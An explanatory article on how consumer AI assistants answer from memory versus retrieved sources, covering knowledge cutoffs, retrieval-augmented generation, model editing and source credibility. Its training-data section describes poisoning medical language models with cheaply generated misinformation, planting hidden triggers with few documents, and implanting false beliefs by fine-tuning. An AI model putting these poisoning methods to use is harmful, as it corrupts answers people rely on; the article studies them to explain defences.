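# Grounding a consumer AI assistant in authoritative sources

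## How an assistant answers from memory and from sources

A consumer AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions from the general public in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a mathematical function fitted to an enormous body of writing to predict text. The assistant can answer a factual question from parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. It can also use retrieval, which means searching the web or another collection and placing the passages it finds in the model's input, and have the model answer from those. Grounding means basing the answer on the supplied sources instead of on parametric knowledge.

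Suppose a government raised the fee for an adult passport from $80 to $95 last month, and someone filling in an application asks an assistant what the passport costs. The model's training text predates the change, so from memory it would probably answer $80. A popular travel blog still lists $80, but the passport office's fee page lists $95.

### What the weights hold

A model's weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers inside it, usually billions of them. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. If thousands of pages contained the old passport fee, "$80" becomes a likely continuation of "an adult passport costs". The model's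 knowledge of the fee is just this tendency, and it learns false figures the same way.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. In most runs they trained the model on each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. After every step they measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of a test sentence. The probability jumped at each exposure and fell again during training on other text. Exact repetition produced bigger jumps than paraphrase but faster forgetting, and the two ended at about the same level. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model learns a fact by accumulating small gains, each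 partly lost to later forgetting. That would explain why models do badly on facts that few documents mention. *LMEnt* (2025) likewise found that a model both learned and forgot facts during training.

A model also has limited space for what it learns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gathers estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters would hold 8 to 16 gigabytes. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that one OLMo model of that size trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. That is many terabytes of text, so the model's weights cannot be a copy of its training data.

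### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives that model, released on 1 September, a cutoff of June 2026. It defines the "reliable" cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". It also lists a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a cutoff of February 2025. All four models in Anthropic's newer line-up, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a cutoff of June 2026 too. If the passport fee rose in November 2026, none of these models has the new fee in its weights unless the government announced the rise before the summer.

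A single cutoff date is a simplification, though. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the effective cutoff, which can differ between parts of the training data, and found that it was often far from the date the developer reported. One reason is that new web crawls contain many old pages. An assistant may therefore still get a fee wrong if it changed shortly before the official cutoff.

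*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured models' knowledge cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events and scoring each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its knowledge was therefore weaker for the last two years or so before its cutoff. Asking a model for its cutoff can't replace this kind of test, because the model may be wrong. Grok-4 gave November 2023, about a year earlier than both its developer's figure and the measured one.

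Failures that nobody notices are more worrying. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for action. The European Union had made that figure its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's likely training cutoff. The model based its answer on older, less protective American standards and gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

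### Why the model keeps no record of its sources

A model without retrieval may well name a source if asked where it learned the passport fee, but it generates that name the same way it generated the fee, by predicting likely text. Pretraining stores no link from a fact to a document. Every passage slightly changes the same weights, and training does not record which passage caused which change.

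Ordinary training teaches a language model facts but not where they came from, which is a separate ability. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, call models "often oblivious" to the sources of their knowledge and blame standard training practice for neglecting attribution. To get a model to cite from memory, they built 100,000 documents from the biographies of invented people, attached an identifier to each, continued the model's training on them, and then taught it to give the identifier along with the answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, applied the idea to Wikipedia, crawled web pages and scientific papers. Studies they cite from 2023 and 2024 found that models working alone invented 86 to 91 per cent of their references, though those models are old and the rates will have changed.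 In their own comparison, GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly than the small models they had trained to cite, but its citations were less reliable.

Researchers who hold the training data can try to trace a model's answer back to the documents it learned from. Their results suggest that often no single document taught the fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact (such as Warsaw and Poland, for the fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital). They also cut many sentences that mention only one half. Accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. They then estimated how much removing each training sentence would change the model's prediction. Of the ten sentences with the largest estimated effect, on average only 19 per cent contained both halves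 of the fact, while 66 per cent contained just one.

Their filter probably missed some wordings, and the models are tiny by present standards. Size seems to matter, since *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that influential passages and fact-stating passages overlap more as models grow. Even with that paper's 8-billion-parameter model, plain keyword search was better than influence estimates at finding the passages that state the fact.

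OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, uses a simpler method. Within seconds, it highlights parts of an answer that appear word for word in the model's 3.2 billion training documents. Its makers warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. For the passport question, the tool might well find a page with "$80" on it, even though the fee is $95.

### Retrieval, step by step

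Retrieval can address both outdated information and missing sources, because the assistant fetches text when the user asks a question, and that text comes with an address. The name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, comes from a 2020 paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined a model's "parametric memory" with a "non-parametric" one, a searchable index of Wikipedia. Consumer assistants now differ from that system in many details but follow the same sequence.

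The assistant first turns the user's question into a search query. For example, "I'm off to Spain in June and my passport's run out, what will it cost me?" might become "adult passport renewal fee". In today's assistants, the model usually writes the query and often decides whether to search.

A search component then looks for passages relevant to the query. Keyword methods score a passage by the words it shares with the query. The main alternative, which Lewis and colleagues used, turns the query and the passages into long lists of numbers, called vectors, so that texts on the same subject get similar vectors. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, computed a vector for each, and looked for the chunks whose vectors best matched the question's vector.

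Ranking then determines which passages reach the model. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with only the top five or ten passages. In 71 per cent of cases in a fact-checking test, the top passage came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence, and in 90 per cent, at least one of the top ten did. For the passport question, the top passages may include both the blog and the official page, or only the blog.

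The system now adds the chosen passages to the question and gives the model the whole as its input. The weights stay as they were. The model predicts an answer just as it predicts any other text, except that "$95" now stands in front of it. Lewis and colleagues combined the passages by a formula. With x for the question, z for a passage and y for the answer,

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top-ranked passages z.

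One way to answer from retrieved passages is to work out how probable an answer is given each passage, weight that probability by how well the passage matched the question, and add up the results. Assistants today mostly skip the weighting and put all the passages into one long input. They also have the model attach citations to its statements, usually as links to the pages it drew on. The model generates these links as part of its answer, so they can be wrong, like anything else in it.

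Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing a model's Wikipedia index would update its answers. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model who held each, once with an index from each date. With the matching index, it correctly named 70 per cent of the 2016 holders and 68 per cent of the 2018 holders. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12 per cent or less. Swapping the index updated the system without retraining, but about three in ten answers were wrong even with the matching index.

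A model also draws on what it learned in training while it reads retrieved passages. When the system wrote about Hemingway, a retrieved passage steered it towards *The Sun Also Rises*, but after the first word of the title the passages hardly mattered, because the model could complete it from memory. On one set of questions, the model was right 11.8 per cent of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. So giving a model sources does not show that its answer rests on them. Bousetouane (2026) adds in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that retrieval "is not automatically grounding", since the results can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete or badly ranked.

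### Correct, supported, authoritative, current

People often call an answer "reliable" without distinguishing whether it is correct, whether its claims are supported, and whether its sources are authoritative and current. An answer is correct if it is true, whatever its sources contain. A claim is supported if the cited source states or implies it, even if the source is wrong. A source is authoritative if it has a recognised responsibility for the matter asked about, or has proved reliable on it. The passport office, for example, is authoritative on passport fees but not on the best month to visit Lisbon. A source is current if it describes things as they stand when the user asks. A recent date doesn't guarantee this, because a travel blogger may have posted this morning and copied last year's fee.

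The passport question is enough to pull all four apart.

| Answer | Source cited | Correct | Supported | Authoritative | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | The official fee page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $95 | The travel blog, which lists $80 | Yes | No | No | No |
| $80 | The travel blog | No | Yes | No | No |
| $80 | A saved copy of the official page from last year | No | Yes | Yes | No |
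| $95 | A traveller's forum post from yesterday that gives the new fee | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| $80 | The official fee page, which lists $95 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The second row is a correct but unsupported answer. This could happen if both pages were in the input and the model took the figure from one and the link from the other. The applicant pays the right amount, but anyone who checks the link finds $80 and has reason to distrust a true answer. The 11.8 per cent that Lewis and colleagues recorded is a similar case.

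The claim in the third row is supported by its source but false, which is worse for the user because checking the citation confirms the error. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that Wikipedia, or any other external source, will probably never be entirely factual. The fourth row is worse still, because both the citation and the issuing office look completely trustworthy. In the last row, the source is sound, but the model still gives its old figure from memory.

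### The argument for grounding

People who want assistants to answer from vetted sources are relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with five premises.

1. A reliable source on the question exists, and someone or something can recognise it as reliable. Here it is the passport office's fee page, which has to stand out from the blog and from commercial sites that sell help with applications.
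2. The system finds that source. The fee page has to turn up in the search, in its present version, and rank high enough to enter the model's input.
3. The model follows it. With $80 in its weights, and perhaps $80 on the blog as well, the model has to go with $95.
4. The answer states what the source states. If $95 is the adult fee for applications by post, the answer must not turn it into the fee for everyone.
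5. The assistant abstains when the source is silent. If the page lists no fee for a replacement passport issued abroad, the assistant has to leave the question open, even though its weights could supply a plausible number.

If all five premises hold, the assistant's answers will be right. The first ensures that the source is correct, the next three that its content reaches the user unchanged, and the fifth that the assistant doesn't fill gaps from parametric knowledge. "Reliable" has to mean right on the question at hand, because if a source is right 99 times in 100 and the other premises hold, the assistant will also repeat the one wrong answer and cite the source for it.

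If all five premises hold, the model's answer will be right, but it can also be right when they don't, either from its weights or by luck. A correct answer about a fee therefore does not show that any of the premises held. Each premise needs its own test because they concern different things, from the state of published information to the behavior of a trained model.

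## Why errors in training data persist

Grounding would matter less if developers could correct a model's weights whenever someone found a mistake. So far they can do this only clumsily, and their chances of success depend on the kind of mistake.

An assistant that gets a passport fee wrong from memory may be repeating a falsehood, relying on an outdated fact, or guessing. If a mistaken fee of $70 had spread from one travel site to hundreds of others, the model would have learned it just as it learns true figures. A fee of $80 may have been right when people wrote the pages but changed later. Hardly any page gives the fee for replacing a lost passport at a small consulate, so the model may produce a plausible figure instead. In each case, the user sees a wrong number stated confidently. Newer training data would help with the outdated fee, and more pages about consulates would help with the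 guess, but neither would remove a falsehood that keeps appearing in the data.

### Falsehoods copied from the data

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is probable given the training text, and distinguishes it from a simple failure to learn. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, failed in the second way when it multiplied 1241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643, since nothing in human writing makes 14,812 a likely answer. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes like this one but repeat more of the misconceptions that people write down.

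Lin and colleagues tested language models on 817 questions they had written, which some people get wrong because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

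The test's design exaggerates the effect somewhat. It counted "No comment" as truthful, which favoured small models because their answers were less informative. The team had also dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which made the test harder for that model than for the rest. But larger models also did worse in model families that weren't used to choose the questions, and they did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception.

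*TruthfulQA* is now outdated as a measure of what models can do, but its explanation has held up better. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, also attributes the result to unwanted imitation. Lin and colleagues added scores for some newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. These did better, though still far worse than the person tested. The gain came from new training methods, which is what we would expect if size alone only improves the imitation. Such training can teach a model not to repeat a famous superstition, but it is less likely to help with an obscure error that nobody has noticed.

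The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is an error of that kind, since no such technique exists. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Digitisation joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Gizmodo credits Retraction Watch with earlier tracing the phrase to a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. These were probably translation errors, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

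Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models snippets of the original papers to continue. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers judged, from what they knew of each model's training data, that the phrase had most likely entered through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. The publisher Elsevier had tried to justify the term in one of them before issuing a correction.

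Prompting a model with text from the original papers shows that it has absorbed the phrase, but not that it would recommend the technique to a student. The test also used models from 2024, so its results don't establish how current ones behave. Still, the error persisted through several generations of models, and if scientists wrote some of the 22 papers with AI help, as the three suspect, those papers may put the error into the next crawl of training data.

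### How little misinformation it takes

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues studied deliberate falsehoods in training data. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes the work as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile. According to TechSpot, the team chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5 per cent of the Pile's documents mentioned these topics. The team used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation, replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant material in one of the three fields with it, and trained models on the result. These models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects the team had left alone.

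The team then tested a smaller share of misinformation. In the best-known result, which Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8 per cent. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. TechSpot adds that over 7 per cent of answers at this level contained incorrect information, but that figure is hard to interpret without the rate for a model trained without the misinformation.

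The 0.001 per cent figure is a share of all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. If 60 topics account for 4.5 per cent of the documents, an average topic accounts for about 0.075 per cent, and the planted text would be a little over 1 per cent of the material on that topic. That share is still small, but it makes the result less startling, and it suggests that subjects with little good coverage are the easiest to corrupt.

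The percentage of bad documents in the training data may even be the wrong measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of planted documents needed to create a hidden trigger for bad behaviour stayed nearly constant as the training sets grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. This result may not apply to false facts, which have to compete with true statements about the same thing.

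Ordinary testing missed the damage because the corrupted medical models did as well as clean ones on all five standard medical benchmarks. Neither careful prompting nor further training on instructions undid the harm, but screening the output did help. The team's program picked out medical terms in an answer and checked the relations between them against a knowledge graph, a vetted database of statements such as which drug treats which condition. NYU Langone, the hospital where the senior researcher Eric Oermann works, reports that the program caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content. That figure doesn't show how often the program flags a sound answer by mistake. The check also doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still produce false answers, and any that the check misses will reach the user.

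### Outdated facts and thin data

Outdated facts persist in training data because they often appear on more pages than their corrections. For example, years of blogs and guidebooks with the old passport fee outnumber the one official page with the new fee, and new web crawls keep collecting them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies suggesting that when training texts disagree, models favour the more frequent claim or the source that looks more trustworthy.

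Models are also less reliable on facts that few people write about. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The open model BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were ten thousand. The questions about rarely mentioned facts weren't harder in themselves, since people who could see the background text did best on them.

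To check that the documents were the cause, the team deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of the dataset, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had been well documented. Sindlinger and colleagues saw a much smaller drop when they cut only individual sentences, perhaps because the rest of each document still connected the two names.

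Larger models did know more, but Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM family and estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The exact figure deserves little weight because it extrapolates so far from one family of 2022 models. Still, in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of the research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that scaling has raised average performance while failures continue on rare, specialised, cultural and time-bound facts. Kandpal and colleagues also compared five large datasets and found that the same questions had few relevant documents in each, so collecting more text of the same kind is unlikely to fix this. Retrieval was more promising, because when the system found a relevant document, accuracy depended much less on how often the fact had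 appeared in training.

When few training documents cover a fact, a model may guess. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) describe repeatedly asking a model where a place called Benedict is. It answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the expected answer, Hubbard County. A model that is repeating an error from its training data should give much the same answer each time, so varied answers are a useful sign of guessing. The model guesses instead of abstaining more because of how developers train and grade it than because documents are missing.

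### Editing a fact in the weights

Changing one fact in a model sounds like a small job, and researchers have developed many methods for it. The most common approach first looks for the point in the model's computation that has most influence on the answer. For "an adult passport costs", this is often where the model processes the last word of the subject, "passport", in a particular layer. The model's state at that point is a list of numbers, k, and a block of weights, W, turns it into another list, Wk. The editor works out the list m that would lead the model to continue with "$95", then looks for a change to the weights, Δ, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

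Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ over the facts to change + λ · Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ over the facts to keep

For the facts to keep, m is the model's existing output, and λ sets how much those facts count. The second half of the sum is necessary because the same weights help produce many other answers.

Published success rates for such edits were as high as about 96 per cent. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that a version of Llama 2 had got wrong. When they asked it the questions again under ordinary conditions, the success rate was 38.5 per cent. The earlier tests had given the model the correct preceding words at every step of its answer, so one wrong word could not lead to more. They had also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid any nonsense that followed. After 1,000 edits in a row with these methods, the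 average success rate was about 10 per cent, and far more than 1,000 public facts change in a year.

Even when a model gives the edited answer, it may not have learned the new fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux was English instead of French. The models then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They did so even when the edit had said that her language was *not* English. All nine editing methods tested failed on negated questions across four datasets. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit only links "Darrieux" to "English" and ignores the words between them. If so, a model edited to say that a passport costs $95 might also complete "A passport does not cost" with "$95".

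Correcting a fact should also change the facts that depend on it and leave other related facts alone. If the adult fee rises, the total for a family should rise too, while the child's fee and the processing time should stay the same. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this with 100 edits about well-known subjects. On one measure, which covers other facts about the same subject that the edit should not have changed, ordinary language models got only 41 to 65 per cent of the answers right. These scores are rough because they cover only the edits that worked, sometimes as few as 18.

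### Training on new facts

The alternative to editing is fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller set of texts. Slocum and colleagues compared the two by implanting 24 false statements, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion parameters. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They asked the model about this directly, and also had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A leading editing method did badly on such tests. Fine-tuning often worked, using 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false statement for granted. The model used the false temperature in its code and defended it through four rounds of argument with another model. Fine-tuning was less effective at implanting blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, firmly.

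A plausible new passport fee should therefore be among the easier facts to teach this way. But 40,000 documents is a lot for one fee. The team also had to tag the invented documents and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages to stop the model from bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated answers.

Fine-tuning on new facts can also damage old ones. Gekhman and colleagues first sorted quiz questions by whether a Google model, PaLM 2-S, already knew the answers, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown ones. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly. As it learned them, it got worse at questions outside the training set, in a nearly straight line:

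accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known examples learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown examples learned)

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can severely damage its existing knowledge. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts until it had learned them all correctly answered 55.8 per cent of the test questions that it had reliably got right before. When training stopped early, it correctly answered 95.6 per cent. Stopping early protects old knowledge but is a poor way to update it, because the model has learned few of the new facts by then.

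According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught small models invented facts and varied the names. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the made-up places had names like "Loc_fcfb42" instead, up to a million new facts did almost no harm. The errors therefore seem to come from overlap between similar things rather than from a lack of capacity in the model. Passport fees would be a bad case because nearly two hundred countries use much the same vocabulary for them.

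Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to reduce the loss of old facts. During training, they penalised the model whenever its predictions drifted from those of a frozen copy saved early in fine-tuning. Accuracy on old facts then fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak, compared with about 15 under ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. The experiments used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answering simple questions, but the result weakens the case that learning new facts must always make a model forget old ones.

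### Retraining

Developers can train a new model instead of patching the old one, but Liu and colleagues call retraining and continual learning "prohibitively expensive" as ways of refreshing knowledge. Developers do train new models regularly, so several of Anthropic's have a cutoff as recent as June 2026, but none will train one just because a fee has changed. A new model also learns whatever is in its training data, so it will pick up the newer fee if enough pages give it, but it will also relearn an old falsehood unless someone removes the pages that contain it.

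Finding the training pages behind an error is hard. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine open models further on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles and tried to identify the article behind each answer. The best conventional search ranked the right article in its top ten 37.3 per cent of the time, and their own method did so 52.2 per cent of the time. On the open web, thousands of pages may repeat an error in different words, and a developer would have to find most of them.

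### Choosing and labelling the training data

Developers can also filter out bad documents before training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.6-billion-parameter model on three collections of web text. It scored best when trained on the collection that a quality classifier had selected from a larger one. Filtering that collection again, to keep the top 70 per cent, raised the average over ten tests only from 55.7 to 56.0. The score on a multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA* rose from 35.2 to 37.8, but that could be chance, given a single training run and some 800 questions.

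A classifier like this one judges a page by its wording, so it can remove junk but can't detect a wrong fee on a well-written page. Filters for specific errors can also remove accurate pages. Snoswell and colleagues note that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would remove the articles that explain the mistake. Having experts read everything isn't feasible either, and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* dismisses it for medical data as impractical and far too expensive.

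Another option is to give good sources more weight by showing the model their pages more often. The evidence for this is indirect. Kandpal and colleagues' results imply that a right answer is more likely when more documents state the fact, and Chang and colleagues found that each exposure raises the probability of a fact a little. But Slocum and colleagues found that many different documents taught a statement more thoroughly than paraphrases of one description. Showing a model the passport office's single page a hundred times may therefore give that page less influence than an authoritative source should have. Weighting also requires someone to decide in advance, for every subject in the data, which sources are good.

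The third approach is to tell the model where each document comes from. Gao and colleagues put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of every document for the first 90 per cent of training. They left it out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without it. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average score of a model trained on 50 per cent more data. Putting a web address in front of a question also gave some control over the trained model's answers. It scored 60.9 per cent on a test of common sense with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

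This falls short of teaching a model which sources to trust. Scrambled addresses also worked, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, raised scores too, although the model had not learned from any such site. They measured general ability, not whether the model gives the passport office's answer when a blog disagrees.

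Labelling may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested it on artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, though they caught up on longer ones. Questions to a consumer assistant are often short. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), most models still train on text without labels and have to tell sources apart mainly by style. It describes the models trained with labels so far as "small proofs of concept" that lack the later training a modern assistant gets.

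## What makes a source authoritative

Most models tell sources apart mainly by style, so somebody has to decide which sources they should trust. The first premise of the argument for grounding is that a reliable source exists and that someone or something can recognise it. Both conditions are easy to meet for a passport fee, but much harder when experts and officials disagree.

### Three grounds of authority

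Some sources are authoritative because they decide the facts they report. The government sets passport fees, and a shop sets its own returns policy. Their web pages only report these decisions, so if a clerk mistyped a passport fee on the government's page, the fee in the regulations would stay the same.

Most facts don't depend on anyone's decision, so we need another reason to trust a source. It may follow a process that catches errors. Journals send papers to outside experts, newspapers employ editors, and statistics offices publish their methods and revise their figures. Or it may have a good record. Someone who has forecast the local snowfall accurately for ten winters is worth listening to, even if no institution checks their work.

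These grounds can lead to different answers. An airline sets a flight's schedule, but if its website shows "on time" while a reliable flight-tracking site shows the aircraft still in another city, the tracking site is the better guide to when the flight will actually leave. During an epidemic, a group with a good forecasting record may be more accurate than a peer-reviewed article that took months to appear.

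A source is therefore authoritative only on particular matters, which have to be stated narrowly. In August 2026 President Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination in the United States and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that research by his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had produced no evidence of such a link. The government sets its recommended vaccine schedule, so its own page is the best source on that schedule, but not on whether vaccines cause autism, which the government can't decide.

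Holding an office also doesn't make someone an expert. Kennedy runs the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but in May 2025 he told people not to take medical advice from him (Schneid, 2025, *RFK Jr Says People Should Not Take Medical Advice From Him*). Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*, found that he made false, misleading or baseless claims about autism, vaccination and acetaminophen (paracetamol) use in pregnancy.

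A process depends on the people who carry it out. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of outside experts, reviews the evidence on screening and other preventive care. HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026) announces eight new members. The panel's record comes from earlier members, so it is weaker evidence about a panel with so many new ones. The appointments don't show that the panel's advice has got worse.

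### Turning authority into a rule

An assistant can't investigate every website it retrieves, so its developer needs a rule that a program can apply in a fraction of a second. Consumer Reports advises people to tell the chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable medical journals. It also advises people to follow the links and check them. For a program to apply this rule, its developer must still specify which institutions are major and which journals are reputable.

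The simplest solution is a list of approved domains (the part of a web address that identifies the site). The program discards search results from anywhere else. An address ending in .gov is easy to approve because only US government bodies can register one. According to the notice at the top of HHS pages, such a site "belongs to an official government organization". The domain establishes who published a page, but not whether its content is true.

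Approving a domain also approves everything on it. A copy of Schneid's article formatted for AI agents contains a sponsored block, headed "Reference Facts and FAQ", that promotes the magazine's newsletters. The block is harmless and labeled, but a program that checks only the domain would let it in along with the reporting. Wikipedia's editors keep a list for their own use that can rate the same publication differently by subject. They treat *Rolling Stone* as generally reliable on culture and generally unreliable on recent politics. Rating by subject fits the idea that a source is authoritative on a particular matter, but it takes far more work and leaves most of the web unrated.

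The best-known criteria for credible health sources come from the National Academy of Medicine, a US body that advises on medicine and health. In *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* (2021), Kington, Arnesen and colleagues proposed that a credible source should be science-based, objective, and transparent and accountable. A science-based source cites its evidence and updates its advice as the evidence changes. An objective one keeps health information separate from financial and political interests, and a transparent one discloses its funding and conflicts of interest.

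Checking all of this for every organisation would take years, so Kington and colleagues suggested relying on vetting that others already do. Accreditation could stand in for reviewing a hospital, a journal index's inclusion requirements for reviewing a journal, and public accountability rules for reviewing a government agency. The first version of their principles left out individuals and commercial companies. YouTube used the principles to decide which health channels to label and promote, and Microsoft's Copilot Health uses them too. The weakness of this shortcut is that a government agency can keep its status under the accountability rules even when a particular page is not science-based.

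Credibility scores cover many more websites, mostly news sites. At Media Bias/Fact Check, which Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015, a small team reads a sample of a site's articles, looks at its sourcing and counts the claims that fact-checkers have found false. The team then rates the site's factual reporting on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Another team might read different articles or weigh a failed fact check differently, and so reach a different rating.

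The PC1 score tries to reduce this dependence on one team. Hause Lin, Jana Lasser and colleagues introduced it in *High Level of Correspondence Across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets* (2023), after comparing six sets of expert ratings and finding that they generally agreed. No set covered every site, so they first estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. They then put the ratings on a common scale and combined them:

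PC1 = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here each z is one rating of the site, and principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, sets the weights w so that the combined score varies as much as possible between sites. Since the experts largely agree, the combined score mostly reflects what their ratings have in common, including any bias they all share. It covers 11,520 domains, but a little-known site's score may rest on one real rating and several estimates. The combined score includes Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

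Neither score is much help in judging a passport office, a small clinic or a local newspaper in a language the raters don't read. This matters when researchers use scores to judge an assistant, as they have done with the sources cited in AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search summaries. Suppose an assistant gives 100 citations: 40 to news sites, 30 to government and hospital pages, and 30 to small sites that nobody has rated. A news score covers only the 40 news citations, and 36 of them pass. A researcher could report that 90 per cent of the rated sources are credible, or that 36 per cent of all the sources are. If the researcher used a list of approved health institutions instead, the result might be 30 per cent.

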